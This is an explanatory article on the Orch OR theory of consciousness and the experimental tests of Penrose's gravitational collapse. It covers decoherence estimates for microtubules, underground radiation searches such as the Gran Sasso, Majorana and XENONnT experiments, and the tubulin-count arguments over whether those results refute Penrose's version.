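# Stuart Hameroff and the experimental tests of Orch OR and Penrose's objective reduction

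## What Orch OR claims and which parts can be tested

Orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, is a theory of consciousness that the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose put forward in the mid-1990s. According to the theory, a moment of consciousness occurs when a quantum state that has built up inside the brain's neurons collapses through an effect of gravity. Most neuroscientists instead expect signalling between neurons to explain consciousness, and physicists and biologists have disputed Orch OR since it appeared. Two lines of experiment now dominate the dispute. One is an underground search for radiation from collapsing quantum states, and the other is measurements of light from microtubules, the protein tubes in which Hameroff and Penrose place these states.

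Hameroff recalls in *Orch OR* that as a medical student in the early 1970s he worked in a cancer laboratory, where he saw microtubules pull chromosomes apart in dividing cells and began to wonder whether they process information. When someone asked how such processing would explain consciousness, he had no answer, and the questioner sent him to Penrose's 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*. In it Penrose, an Oxford professor who later shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on black holes, argued that human understanding cannot be a computation. He based this on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose held that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so the brain must draw on physics that no computer can reproduce. He looked for that physics in the collapse of quantum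 states but didn't know where in the brain it might happen, and Hameroff proposed microtubules.

The theory therefore rules out consciousness in ordinary computers. Hameroff (2022) writes in *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton* that viewing the brain as "a complex computer of simple neurons" cannot account for consciousness. According to the host's summary of an April 2025 interview for the podcast Diamond Mind, he maintained that silicon machines cannot be conscious and that quantum computers made of organic molecules might be the way forward.

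### Three separate claims

A quantum particle can be in a superposition, a combination of alternatives such as being in two places at once. The Schrödinger equation describes how a superposition evolves, smoothly and predictably. Nothing in the equation selects one alternative, yet every measurement finds just one. The change from several alternatives to one is called collapse, and physicists disagree about whether it is a real process. Some treat it as a change in the observer's knowledge, and others hold that every alternative persists in a separate world.

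Penrose's answer is objective reduction (OR), the proposal that collapse is real and that gravity causes it without an observer. In general relativity, mass curves spacetime, so a mass in two places at once would put two slightly different spacetimes into superposition. Penrose argues that such a state is unstable. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) stress in *Consciousness in the universe* that this reverses an older idea in which a conscious observer causes the collapse. In Orch OR, the collapse comes first, and a suitably organised collapse is the conscious moment.

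Microtubules are hollow cylinders about 25 nanometres across that stiffen cells and serve as tracks for molecular cargo. Their walls usually consist of 13 columns of tubulin, a peanut-shaped protein with two similar halves. A neuron holds roughly 10⁹ tubulins. Each tubulin contains amino acids, such as tryptophan, with rings of mobile electrons. Hameroff and Penrose suppose that the electric or magnetic orientation of these rings can take two opposite values or a superposition of both. A one-nanometre shift in the electrons would move nearby atomic nuclei by a few femtometres (10⁻¹⁵ m), about the width of a nucleus, and the gravitational effect would depend on this displacement of mass.

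In early versions of the theory, the whole tubulin protein switched shape. Critics objected in *The Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness is Not Biologically Feasible* (2009) that tubulin would have to switch coherently and fast. Hameroff and Penrose later accepted that large synchronised shape changes would take too much energy and release too much heat, and now rely on the electrons alone. This revision answers the objection but changes what experimenters should look for.

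The philosopher Kelvin McQueen divides the theory into "OR" and "Orch" in McQueen (2023), *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* For the purpose of testing it helps to divide "Orch" again, which leaves three claims:

- Gravity makes superpositions collapse, at a rate that depends on the masses involved.
- Microtubules in the brain hold superpositions long enough to reach that collapse.
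- Those collapses are moments of consciousness.

Penrose could be right that gravity causes quantum states to collapse even if this never happens in neurons, and microtubules could hold long-lived quantum states that have nothing to do with conscious experience.

Physicists can test the claim about gravity without a brain. Hameroff and Penrose suggest putting a crystal 10 micrometres wide into a superposition of two positions an atomic nucleus's width apart, keeping it there for seconds or minutes, and checking whether the superposition collapses when the theory predicts. In 2014 they judged this close to the limit of current technology. Physicists can also test the claim less directly by looking for side effects that particular collapse models predict, as the underground experiment did.

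Quantum states in microtubules can also be tested, at least in purified samples at body temperature. Testing for them in living brains is much harder. The theory requires microtubules in many neurons to share one quantum state, and even *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025), which is sympathetic to the theory, calls this "a feature which has yet to be proven". No instrument registers experience directly, so an experiment on the claim that collapse is identical to experience could show at most that consciousness comes and goes with some state of the microtubules.

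### The formula and the tubulin count

Penrose and, independently and earlier, the physicist Lajos Diósi arrived at the same estimate of how long a superposition lasts:

t = ħ/E_G

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two mass distributions. For a rigid object in two positions, E_G is the energy it would take to pull one copy away from the other against their mutual gravity. The time t is an average, like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and individual collapses happen at random. More displaced mass means faster collapse. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a lone electron could stay in superposition for thousands of years, and a 10-kilogram cat for far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds.

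Their worked example starts from brain rhythms. Electrical activity at about 40 cycles per second often accompanies consciousness, so they set t at 25 milliseconds, the length of one cycle. The formula then gives

E_G = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J s) / (0.025 s) ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ J.

To find how much tubulin this takes, Hameroff and Penrose treat the protein as a collection of carbon nuclei, each displaced by about its own width. One nucleus contributes roughly Gm²/a, where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of the nucleus (2 × 10⁻²⁶ kg) and a is its radius, which they take as 2.5 femtometres. This is about 10⁻⁴⁷ J, so the total requires about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. They estimate that this takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, with 20,000 nuclei in each. A tubulin has the mass of only about 9,000 carbon atoms, so the count is accurate to within a factor of about two, which is acceptable for figures they call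 "extremely rough".

Converting tubulins to neurons requires a less constrained assumption about what share of a neuron's 10⁹ tubulins take part. If the share is 0.1%, each neuron supplies a million tubulins, and the conscious moment needs 20,000 neurons. (McQueen gives the share as 0.001%, but that would require two million neurons.) Hameroff and Penrose point out that 20,000 falls within the 10,000 to 100,000 neurons that several neuroscientists have proposed for a working group of cells. This agreement is weak evidence because nobody has measured the share, and 1% or 0.01% would have given 2,000 or 200,000 neurons.

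The collapse time is adjustable too. The 2014 paper allows times from half a second, which needs about 10⁹ tubulins, down to a hundredth of a second. It also introduces a "beat frequency" version in which collapse could come after only 10⁻⁸ seconds. In this version, two oscillations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz produce a beat at 40 hertz, the difference between them, and the beat sets the rhythm of consciousness. Such fast collapse needs a far larger superposition, which Hameroff and Penrose put at 10⁹ neurons, or one percent of the brain. But scaling up their 25-millisecond example gives 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins. If 0.1% of each neuron's tubulin takes part, that is half the brain, so the smaller figure works only if the share is much larger. McQueen notes that Hameroff and Penrose have since moved from 25 milliseconds to a range of values.

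E_G in this example is a trillion times smaller than the thermal energy of a single particle at body temperature (around 4 × 10⁻²¹ J), so it is hard to see how gravity could influence a protein. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E_G only determines how long the superposition lasts and does not push anything. (They give E_G as 10⁻²⁹ J here, which does not match their formula, but their reply does not depend on the number.) The reply is fair, but it leaves open whether the brain's heat would destroy the superposition long before gravity could act.

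### The warm-brain objection

When a particle is in a superposition of positions, a passing ion or molecule carries away information about the particle's position if its own path depends on where the particle is. This makes the superposition unusable, an effect physicists call decoherence. Decoherence is why many quantum computers run close to absolute zero, and why a warm, wet brain looks like a poor place for a quantum computer.

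The best-known estimate comes from the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, considered a kink of electric charge travelling along a microtubule and asked how long it could be in two places at once. For the disturbance from one nearby ion, the time is roughly

t_dec ≈ a³√(mkT) / (N g q² s),

where a is the distance to the ion, m its mass, kT the thermal energy, N the number of charges in the kink, q the charge of one electron, g the constant in Coulomb's law and s the distance between the two superposed positions. Tegmark took about 1,000 charges, an ion 26 nanometres away and a separation larger than the tube's 24-nanometre width. The result was about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thought and speech take between a hundredth of a second and a second, so the estimate falls short by more than ten orders of magnitude, and Tegmark had left out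 other ions and collisions with water, which would shorten it further.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had attacked a model nobody held. In Orch OR, the superposed positions are separated by the width of an atomic nucleus, about ten million times less than Tegmark assumed. Because the separation, s, is in the denominator, this change alone lengthens the decoherence time by the same factor. They also replaced the kink's net charge with tubulin's electric dipole, because surrounding ions screen most of the charge, and used a dielectric constant of 10 to account for the watery medium weakening electric forces. Their corrected time is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

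That is still at least 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond collapse. To close the gap, Hagan and colleagues supposed that a gel of the protein actin forms around bundles of microtubules and orders the water there, keeping disruptive ions about ten times further away. With this shielding, they estimated that the quantum state would last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds. They also suggested that the cell's energy supply might sustain the state faster than the surroundings destroy it, as pumping does in a laser.

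The correction about distance is sound if one accepts Orch OR's account of what is in superposition. The rest of the reply is weaker. Its formula uses the dipole of a single tubulin, and a larger dipole means a shorter decoherence time, but the 25-millisecond example needs 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in one shared state. The gel was a conjecture, and in 2014 Hameroff and Penrose described it as perhaps "a moot point". By then they relied on experiments by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan, which found that microtubules conduct alternating current unusually well at certain frequencies. They interpreted a resonance at 10 kilohertz as coherence lasting 10⁻⁴ seconds. But a resonance frequency gives the period of an oscillation, and classical objects also resonate, so the measurement does not by itself show that a superposition lasted that long.

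Hagan and colleagues also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions decay faster as the temperature falls, contrary to all experience with quantum devices. *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) counters that this criticism mistakes the temperature regime in which decoherence occurs. No measurement has yet settled the question. According to a March 2026 review, *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, the estimates differ by orders of magnitude and evidence for long-lived coherence in microtubules at body temperature is lacking.

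### Hameroff's conditions for falsification

Hameroff has long presented falsifiability as a strength of the theory, as in the title of Hameroff (2021), *'Orch OR' is the most complete, and most easily falsifiable theory of consciousness*. He, Penrose and a group of experimenters set out a two-step test. The group would first look for quantum optical states, meaning collective or unusually long-lasting responses to light, in microtubules at physiological conditions. If it found them, it would add general anaesthetics and see whether the drugs dampen those states. Hameroff writes that failure at either step would "effectively 'falsify' Orch OR".

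Anaesthetics are useful here because they switch off consciousness while much other brain activity continues. Hameroff believes they do this by binding in the oily regions of tubulin that hold the electron rings. The traditional view is that they act on proteins in the neuron's outer membrane.

The difficulty of the test depends on what counts as a quantum optical state. Hameroff's list of such effects includes fluorescence, which tryptophan shows in many proteins with no proposed link to consciousness, so microtubules would almost certainly pass by that standard. Orch OR needs a state that spans very many tubulins and lasts until gravity can collapse it. The anaesthetic step is harder to pass, but a drug that binds to a protein may change how the protein interacts with light even if that light has no role in the brain. Hameroff plans to compare how strongly different anaesthetics affect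 the light with their potency in patients, and says that a match would make the optical effect "a presumptive correlate of consciousness". Neither step measures gravity or collapse, so a microtubule sample could pass both even if Penrose's account of collapse were wrong.

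## The Gran Sasso experiment and the case against Orch OR

Hameroff's two-step test concerns only microtubules. The best-known evidence on gravitational collapse comes from a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where physicists looked for faint radiation that Diósi's model of collapse predicts. In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021) reported far less radiation than the most natural version of the model requires. Diósi was a co-author. Some of the same physicists then applied the result to the brain and calculated that Orch OR would need more tubulin than a brain contains.

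### Why collapse should produce radiation

The Diósi–Penrose formula gives the lifetime of a superposition but doesn't describe how the collapse unfolds. Diósi published a full equation of motion in the late 1980s. In his model, the gravitational potential fluctuates slightly and randomly around its Newtonian value. A mass in two places at once experiences different fluctuations in each place, and these destroy the superposition in about the time the formula predicts.

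The noise also gives every particle a constant stream of tiny jolts, because a slope in the gravitational potential accelerates any mass and the noise keeps changing that slope at random. The jolts have no preferred direction, so they leave the particle's average momentum unchanged, but its average squared momentum grows. Accelerated electric charges emit electromagnetic waves, so if Diósi's equation is right, protons and electrons everywhere must be giving off photons.

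The experimenters didn't have to prepare a superposition, because the noise acts on all matter all the time, so a block of germanium at rest should radiate. Testing the collapse time directly is much harder. Donadi and colleagues cite a proposal by Penrose and others to put a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kg in two places at once. According to the formula, this superposition would collapse within 2 to 13 milliseconds. The heaviest molecules used in comparable experiments until then weighed around 10⁻²³ kg.

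Penrose never adopted Diósi's equation, and his defenders reply that the collapse he proposed does not emit radiation. Donadi and colleagues argue that the equation follows from the collapse time plus one minimal assumption, that collapse happens at random and at a constant average rate, like radioactive decay. They add that Penrose explicitly used this assumption in a paper on Bose–Einstein condensates, clouds of ultracold atoms that share one quantum state. If they are right, the experiment tests Penrose's idea as well as Diósi's.

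### The role of R0

The formula for gravitational self-energy gives an infinite value for a particle with no size, which would make collapse instantaneous. To avoid this, Diósi and Penrose both spread each particle's mass over a length, R0. A smaller R0 concentrates the mass, which speeds up collapse and strengthens the jolts.

Diósi first set R0 to the size of an atomic nucleus, about 10⁻¹⁵ m. According to McQueen, critics objected in 1990 that this would make matter detectably radioactive. Donadi and colleagues calculate that it would also heat a gas of free particles by about 10⁻⁴ degrees per second, or nearly nine degrees a day. The alternative was to make R0 a new constant of nature, which experiments would have to determine.

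Penrose instead takes R0 from the spread of the particle's own quantum state, which physicists can calculate for a given material. For each nucleus in a germanium crystal at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the spread is about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ m. Using this value in Diósi's equation leaves nothing to adjust. Donadi and colleagues set out to test this version of the model, which they call the "natural parameter-free version".

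The rate at which matter should emit photons is

dΓ/dω = (2/3) × G e² N² N_a / (π^(3/2) ε₀ c³ R0³ ω)

The left-hand side is the number of photons per second per unit of angular frequency ω. On the right, G is the gravitational constant, e the charge of a proton, N the number of protons in each atom, N_a the number of atoms, ε₀ the electric constant and c the speed of light.

The factor N² arises because the protons in a nucleus radiate together. They are much closer to each other than one wavelength of the emitted light, so their waves add up in step. The combined wave from germanium's 32 protons is 32 times as strong as the wave from one proton, and a wave's energy is proportional to the square of its strength, so the factor is 1,024. At the energies of this experiment, the electrons are many wavelengths away from the nucleus and radiate separately, so they would add only about 32 to this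 factor. Donadi and colleagues left the electrons out, which lowers the predicted signal and makes their limit more conservative.

The radiation depends on R0 through the sharpness of the noise. In *Atomic correlation effects in collapse-induced spontaneous radiation*, Manti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) derive the strength of the jolts by applying to the noise the mathematical operation that recovers a mass density from its potential in Newton's theory. A fixed mass spread over a region of width R0 has a density proportional to 1/R0³, and the radiation is proportional to the same factor. Halving R0 makes the radiation eight times stronger, so a search for photons constrains R0 tightly.

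### What the detector recorded

The detector was a cylinder of very pure germanium, 8 centimetres in diameter and 8 centimetres long, with an active mass of about 2 kg. It also served as a source of the radiation. The team surrounded it with 62 kg of copper, whose protons should radiate too, and enclosed both in a shield of 5 centimetres of copper and at least 25 centimetres of lead. A steel housing flushed with nitrogen kept out radon, a radioactive gas. About 1,400 metres of rock above the laboratory cut the flux of cosmic rays nearly a millionfold.

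Donadi and colleagues used about 62 days of data from 2014 and 2015. They predicted the ordinary background by measuring the radioactivity of each component and simulating how its photons would travel through the apparatus. They analyzed only photon energies between 1,000 and 3,800 keV, because below this range the simulation did not account for some effects of cosmic rays and of radioactive lead in the shield. The detector recorded 576 events in this range, compared with the 506 predicted by the simulation.

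The excess of 70 events is larger than chance alone would usually produce. Random variation in a count of 506 is about 22, so if the background were known perfectly, the excess would be a three-sigma effect, which physicists treat as a hint. But the background was estimated by simulation, and a simulation that missed an eighth of the ordinary radioactivity would leave about the same gap. Nothing identified the extra events as collapse radiation. Donadi and colleagues therefore calculated an upper limit on the collapse radiation. Given 576 counts, the true average is below 617 with 95% probability. Subtracting the background leaves at most about 109 events that collapse could have produced.

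Their formula for the expected signal, which takes in all the materials and the efficiency of the detector, is

signal = 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ m³ / R0³

For the parameter-free value of R0, 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ m, this gives about 144,000 events, 250 times as many as the detector recorded from all sources. A signal of about 110 events corresponds to R0 = 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ m (the rounded formula gives 114). Any smaller R0 would have produced too much radiation, so 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ m is a lower limit, about eleven times the parameter-free value.

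The exclusion of the parameter-free version hardly depends on the background simulation. Even if all 576 events had been collapse radiation, R0 would be about 0.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ m, still six times too large for that version.

### Stricter limits from later searches

Two later experiments raised the limit. The Majorana Demonstrator, an array of germanium detectors in a former gold mine in South Dakota, looked for a rare form of nuclear decay. *A Search for Spontaneous Radiation from Wavefunction Collapse in the Majorana Demonstrator* (Arnquist, Avignone and colleagues, 2022) reports no collapse radiation in the detectors' data between 19 and 100 keV, from an exposure equivalent to running 37.5 kg of germanium for a year. The corrected limit, calculated with the same emission formula that Donadi and colleagues used, is R0 > 2.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ m.

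This also rules out collapse as the source of the Gran Sasso excess. If those 70 events had come from collapse, R0 would be about 0.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ m, and the radiation in the Majorana detectors would have been about 60 times stronger than their limit allows.

The formula is less reliable at X-ray energies, however, because X-ray wavelengths are comparable to the size of an atom. Piscicchia (2025), in *Searching for signal of quantum collapse through X-ray emission patterns*, gives the example of a 15 keV photon, whose wavelength of 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ m falls between the radii of germanium's inner and outer electron orbits. At such wavelengths, electrons begin to radiate in step with each other and with the nucleus, and their negative charge makes their waves cancel part of the nuclear emission. Piscicchia and colleagues worked out this effect in 2024.

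The arithmetic is simplest in the extreme case where the whole atom receives the same jolt and the wavelength is much longer than the atom. For an atom with N protons and N electrons, the emission is then proportional to

N² + N − 2N² + N(N − 1) = 0

The terms stand for the protons together, each electron alone, the cancellation between electrons and protons, and the pairs of different electrons. A neutral atom jolted as a unit doesn't radiate. In Diósi's model, jolts at two points are alike only if the points lie within roughly R0 of each other, so the amount of cancellation depends on R0. Other collapse models, in which the noise varies over much longer distances, predict a different X-ray spectrum, so a detected signal could in principle show which model was right.

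*Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2025) reports the first search that allowed for this cancellation. XENONnT, a dark-matter detector at Gran Sasso, holds 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon. Its first run provided 1.16 tonne-years of data between 1 and 140 keV and showed no significant excess. The resulting limit is R0 > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m at 95% confidence, the strictest so far.

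The three published limits are not directly comparable because they don't all use the same formula. Diósi's equation contains a factor G/2 where Donadi and colleagues, following one of Penrose's papers, used 4πG. Their choice makes the predicted radiation 8π (about 25) times stronger and raises the limit on R0 by a factor of about 2.9, the cube root of 8π. Arnquist and colleagues used the same formula as Donadi, while Aprile and colleagues followed Diósi. The table puts all three limits on Diósi's scale.

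| Experiment | Photon energies (keV) | Published lower limit on R0 (10⁻¹⁰ m) | Limit on Diósi's scale (10⁻¹⁰ m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso germanium detector | 1,000–3,800 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Majorana Demonstrator | 19–100 | 2.54 | 0.87 |
| XENONnT | 1–140 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, put the improvement from Gran Sasso to XENONnT at 8.3 times. They converted the Majorana figure to Diósi's scale but apparently not the Gran Sasso one. On a single scale, the improvement is about 24 times. The conversion weakens the original result but does not overturn it, because on Diósi's scale the parameter-free version predicts about 5,700 events instead of 144,000, which is still ten times the number the detector recorded.

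Diósi's model survives if R0 is a free constant above the XENONnT limit. R0 can't be arbitrarily large, because collapse would then be too slow to explain why people never see everyday objects in two places. Aprile and colleagues cite an upper bound of about 10⁻⁷ m for objects 10 micrometres across, so the remaining allowed values span a little over two powers of ten.

All three limits also assume that the noise is equally strong at every frequency. Manti and colleagues show that if the noise faded above some energy E_c, the emission at photon energy E would be multiplied by E_c²/(E_c² + E²), so a low enough cutoff would make the radiation too weak to detect. Curceanu and colleagues accept this possibility but insist that anyone who proposes a cutoff must specify it and test it against experiments at lower frequencies.

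### From germanium to tubulin

A larger R0 means slower collapse, and Orch OR needs collapse within a fraction of a second. In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi, Curceanu and two colleagues calculated how much tubulin would have to take part if R0 is at least the Gran Sasso limit. Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) describes the two cases they considered, in which the superposed positions are separated by the width of either an atomic nucleus or a tubulin protein.

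Penrose favours the nuclear case, which requires about 10²³ tubulins for a collapse time of 25 milliseconds. The whole brain has about 10²⁰. Hameroff and Penrose's original estimate for the same collapse time was 2 × 10¹⁰.

The number grows so much because Hameroff and Penrose treated each nucleus as a compact ball that moves by its own width, so that its two positions barely overlap. If the mass is spread over 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ m, a shift of a few femtometres leaves the two copies almost perfectly on top of each other. For a shift d much smaller than R0, the self-energy of one nucleus of mass m is roughly

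E_G ≈ G m² d² / (2 R0³)

For a carbon nucleus shifted by 5 femtometres, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ J, compared with 10⁻⁴⁷ J in the original estimate. Reaching the required total of 4 × 10⁻³³ J takes about 2 × 10²⁷ nuclei. At Hameroff and Penrose's 20,000 nuclei per tubulin, that is 10²³ tubulins, the same as the published figure.

This estimate combines Diósi's G/2 with a limit on R0 that Donadi and colleagues derived using 4πG. Using the same value in both places would lower the count by a factor of about 25, to 4 × 10²¹, which is still 40 times what the brain contains. Also assuming a collapse time of half a second, the longest that Hameroff and Penrose allow, would lower it to about twice what the brain contains. The most favourable assumptions therefore nearly eliminate the shortfall if only the Gran Sasso limit is considered.

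Under the XENONnT limit, the brain again has too little tubulin. With R0 at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m, the same formula gives about 6 × 10²⁵ tubulins for a 25-millisecond collapse. That is probably too high, because neighbouring nuclei lie closer together than this R0 and their smeared masses overlap. Nuclei that shifted in the same direction would then act partly as one larger mass and collapse sooner. A rough allowance for this reduces the number by a factor of a few hundred, but even with a half-second collapse, the brain would still have far too little tubulin.

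In the protein-scale case, the superposed positions are about 3 nanometres apart, and Derakhshani and colleagues found that about 10¹² tubulins would be enough. At this distance the two copies of a tubulin overlap little, so the whole protein counts as a single mass. Its self-energy is then roughly GM²/r, where M is the protein's mass and r its radius, and R0 hardly affects the result. The brain has plenty of tubulin for this, since a million neurons would be enough if each contributed a million tubulins, as in Hameroff and Penrose's example.

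The objection is that no known mechanism could hold so much matter in a superposition of that size. Physics World gives the mass as 10⁻¹⁶ kg, but 10¹² tubulins, at about 1.8 × 10⁻²² kg each, weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ kg, over a million times more. The smaller figure corresponds to about half a million tubulins, roughly what the example assigns to one neuron.

The larger mass strengthens the critics' point. Donadi and colleagues mention an experiment on vibrating diamonds that produced a collective superposition of similar mass, around 10⁻¹⁰ kg. The displacement was about 10⁻¹¹ m, and the state lasted about 10⁻¹² s. Protein-scale Orch OR would need a displacement 300 times larger and a state lasting more than ten billion times as long, in warm tissue. It would also need the large movements of tubulin that Hameroff and Penrose have abandoned.

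*At the crossroad of the search for spontaneous radiation*, a summary from Centro Ricerche Enrico Fermi, the institute of one of the co-authors, calls Orch OR "highly implausible in all the cases analyzed" when it is based on the simplest model of gravity-related collapse. Only the argument against the nuclear case depends on the underground radiation measurements. The protein-scale case would be just as implausible without them. Derakhshani and colleagues limited their conclusion to the simplest model because it is known to violate energy conservation, as its jolts keep adding energy to matter. They planned to develop versions that conserve energy and to repeat the tubulin calculation with them.

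## Whether the result reaches Penrose's version of collapse

Donadi and colleagues concluded from the missing radiation that Penrose's proposal for gravity-related collapse, "in the present formulation, is ruled out". McQueen replies that "nothing Penrose has put forward has been refuted". He accepts the measurements and agrees that they exclude a variant of Orch OR built on Diósi's equation, but argues that nobody ever advocated this variant and that it contradicts what Hameroff and Penrose believe. The disagreement is therefore over whether Penrose's own account of collapse implies radiation. If it does, the missing radiation counts against it. If only Diósi's equation implies radiation, Orch OR has lost one possible foundation.

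### Whose model the experiment excluded

The excluded model combines Diósi's equation of motion with a value of R0 that comes from Penrose's rule for spreading out a particle's mass. McQueen overlooks Penrose's contribution and identifies the model with Diósi's version from the 1980s, whose R0 was about 5,000 times smaller. Donadi and colleagues did test Penrose's rule, but only in combination with an equation that Penrose had not proposed.

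Hameroff and Penrose (2014) also encouraged readers to equate Penrose's proposal with Diósi's by writing that quantum computations in microtubules end by "Diósi–Penrose 'objective reduction'". McQueen responds that the proposals share only the formula for how long a superposition lasts. The shared name explains why experimenters treated the two proposals as one, but it is weak evidence that Penrose accepted Diósi's equation.

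### The disputed step

If collapse happens at a constant average rate, as Donadi and colleagues assume, the probability that a superposition of two positions survives for a time t is exp(−E_G t/ħ). They apply this rule to every pair of positions within a particle's quantum state, however close together. For positions a small distance d apart, E_G is proportional to d², so the collapse rate can be written as Λd², where Λ depends on the particle's mass and on R0. Quantum mechanics then gives

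d⟨p²⟩/dt = 2ħ²Λ

where ⟨p²⟩ is the particle's average squared momentum along one direction. It grows because of the uncertainty principle: confining a particle to a narrower range of positions widens its range of momenta. The predicted radiation comes from this growth.

The physicist Ivette Fuentes, who works with Penrose, has objected that the germanium was never in a superposition. If Diósi's equation is right, that doesn't matter, because every particle's quantum state is slightly spread out. Her objection holds only if Penrose's collapse doesn't affect such ordinary states, which is disputed.

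Penrose's supporters disagree about whether collapse is random. Penrose assumed a constant rate of collapse in his 2019 paper on Bose–Einstein condensates, written with Fuentes and Richard Howl. *Conscious active inference II*, a 2025 paper that builds on Orch OR, likens the average collapse time to a radioactive half-life. But *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* describes Penrose's law of collapse as neither random nor algorithmic. No known physics predicts the exact moment of collapse. Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem requires a collapse law like this, because a computer can simulate a merely random process. He could keep both ideas if the timing were random and the selection of an outcome were not, but he has no finished theory that separates them.

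Random timing also isn't enough to produce radiation. A half-life gives the average time at which a superposition ends but doesn't specify what happens to the particle's motion. Donadi and colleagues present randomness as their one minimal addition, but their equation also assumes that each collapse squeezes the particle into a smaller region from that moment on, an assumption Penrose rejects.

### Collapse that acts backwards in time

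The squeezing is a problem for most theories of collapse. If a collapse fixed a particle's position exactly, its momentum would become completely uncertain, so it could shoot off at any speed. The two best-studied collapse models, GRW and CSL, avoid this by confining the particle to a small region instead of a point. Collapse still jolts the particle in these models, but more gently.

In Penrose's version, as McQueen explains it, collapse is instantaneous and retroactive. When a superposition of two positions collapses to one of them, the particle's past changes too, so that it was always fairly well localised there. A spread-out particle never suddenly shrinks, so it undergoes no large acceleration.

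Penrose has another reason for wanting retroactive collapse. When two particles are entangled, and so share one quantum state, measuring one seems to settle the state of the other immediately, even if it is far away. But in relativity, observers who move differently disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so "immediately" has no single meaning. Penrose (2026) argues in *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality* that gravitational collapse makes sense only if "quantum reality" is distinct from familiar classical reality and has a different relation to the flow of time. Without some distinction of this kind, the idea looks contradictory, because a particle that had always been in one place could not have been in the superposition whose collapse put it there.

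Penrose raised the idea of retroactivity in *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989, so he did not invent it to escape the Gran Sasso result. But when McQueen uses retroactivity against the radiation argument, he cites a chapter that Penrose published in 2022, after the experiment. McQueen also claims only that the accelerations are "never large". Small ones could still produce some radiation, and nobody can calculate how much without an equation.

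The experimenters have since moved towards McQueen's position. In June 2022 the Foundational Questions Institute, which helped to fund the work, issued a press release, *Collapsing a leading theory for the quantum origin of consciousness*. It paraphrases Catalina Curceanu, who led the experiments, as conceding that Penrose's original model did not predict spontaneous radiation and "has not been ruled out". This is a fairer account of the evidence than the original paper's conclusion, because the data exclude Penrose's R0 only if Diósi's equation is also correct.

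Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, also judge that Penrose's model remains plausible. They overstate the case against Diósi when they call his radiation prediction refuted, since his model is still viable if R0 is large enough.

### Hameroff's response

Hameroff appears to have made no direct public reply to the experiment. He does not mention it on his web page about testing Orch OR or in his June 2022 article on the neuronal cytoskeleton, which came out more than a year after the result was published. If he did reply, it is most likely in his 2022 book chapter *Orch OR and the quantum biology of consciousness*. McQueen lists the chapter among the references but attributes no reply to Hameroff, and takes the defence from Penrose.

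In the June 2022 article, Hameroff does use retroactive collapse, but for a different purpose. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet found that conscious perception of a stimulus seems to require 300 to 500 milliseconds of brain activity, yet people often respond within about 100. Libet proposed that the brain refers the experience back to an earlier time. Hameroff suggests that Penrose's collapse could be the physical mechanism for this, which would allow conscious control of fast actions. Hameroff himself says that mainstream neuroscientists rejected Libet's interpretation, so that interpretation offers little independent support for retroactivity.

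Hameroff also still uses the original estimate of gravitational self-energy. He calculates that conscious events at 10 megahertz would need about 10¹⁶ tubulins, roughly a thousandth of those in the brain. This agrees with the 2014 calculation, which treats each nucleus as a compact ball.

Retroactive collapse does not justify treating nuclei as compact. Even if the Gran Sasso limit on R0 does not apply to Penrose's version of collapse, his own rule gives a value for germanium about 2,000 times the nuclear radius that he and Hameroff used. If the carbon nuclei in tubulin have a similar spread and shift by 5 femtometres, the self-energy formula for small shifts gives about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁷ J per nucleus. A 25-millisecond collapse then needs nearly 10²⁰ tubulins, about as many as the whole brain contains, and a half-second collapse needs around 4 × 10¹⁸, or 4% of the brain's tubulin. These figures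 are rough, because germanium at the temperature of liquid nitrogen is a poor proxy for warm protein. Still, whether or not collapse produces radiation, Hameroff and Penrose need either a reason to treat nuclei as compact or a much larger share of the brain's tubulin.

### What the missing equations cost

The radiation test doesn't rule out Penrose's version of collapse, partly because that version predicts less. Derakhshani, Diósi, Curceanu and their colleagues criticized this in their paper on Orch OR, writing that the lack of a general mathematical model "can be regarded as a weak point".

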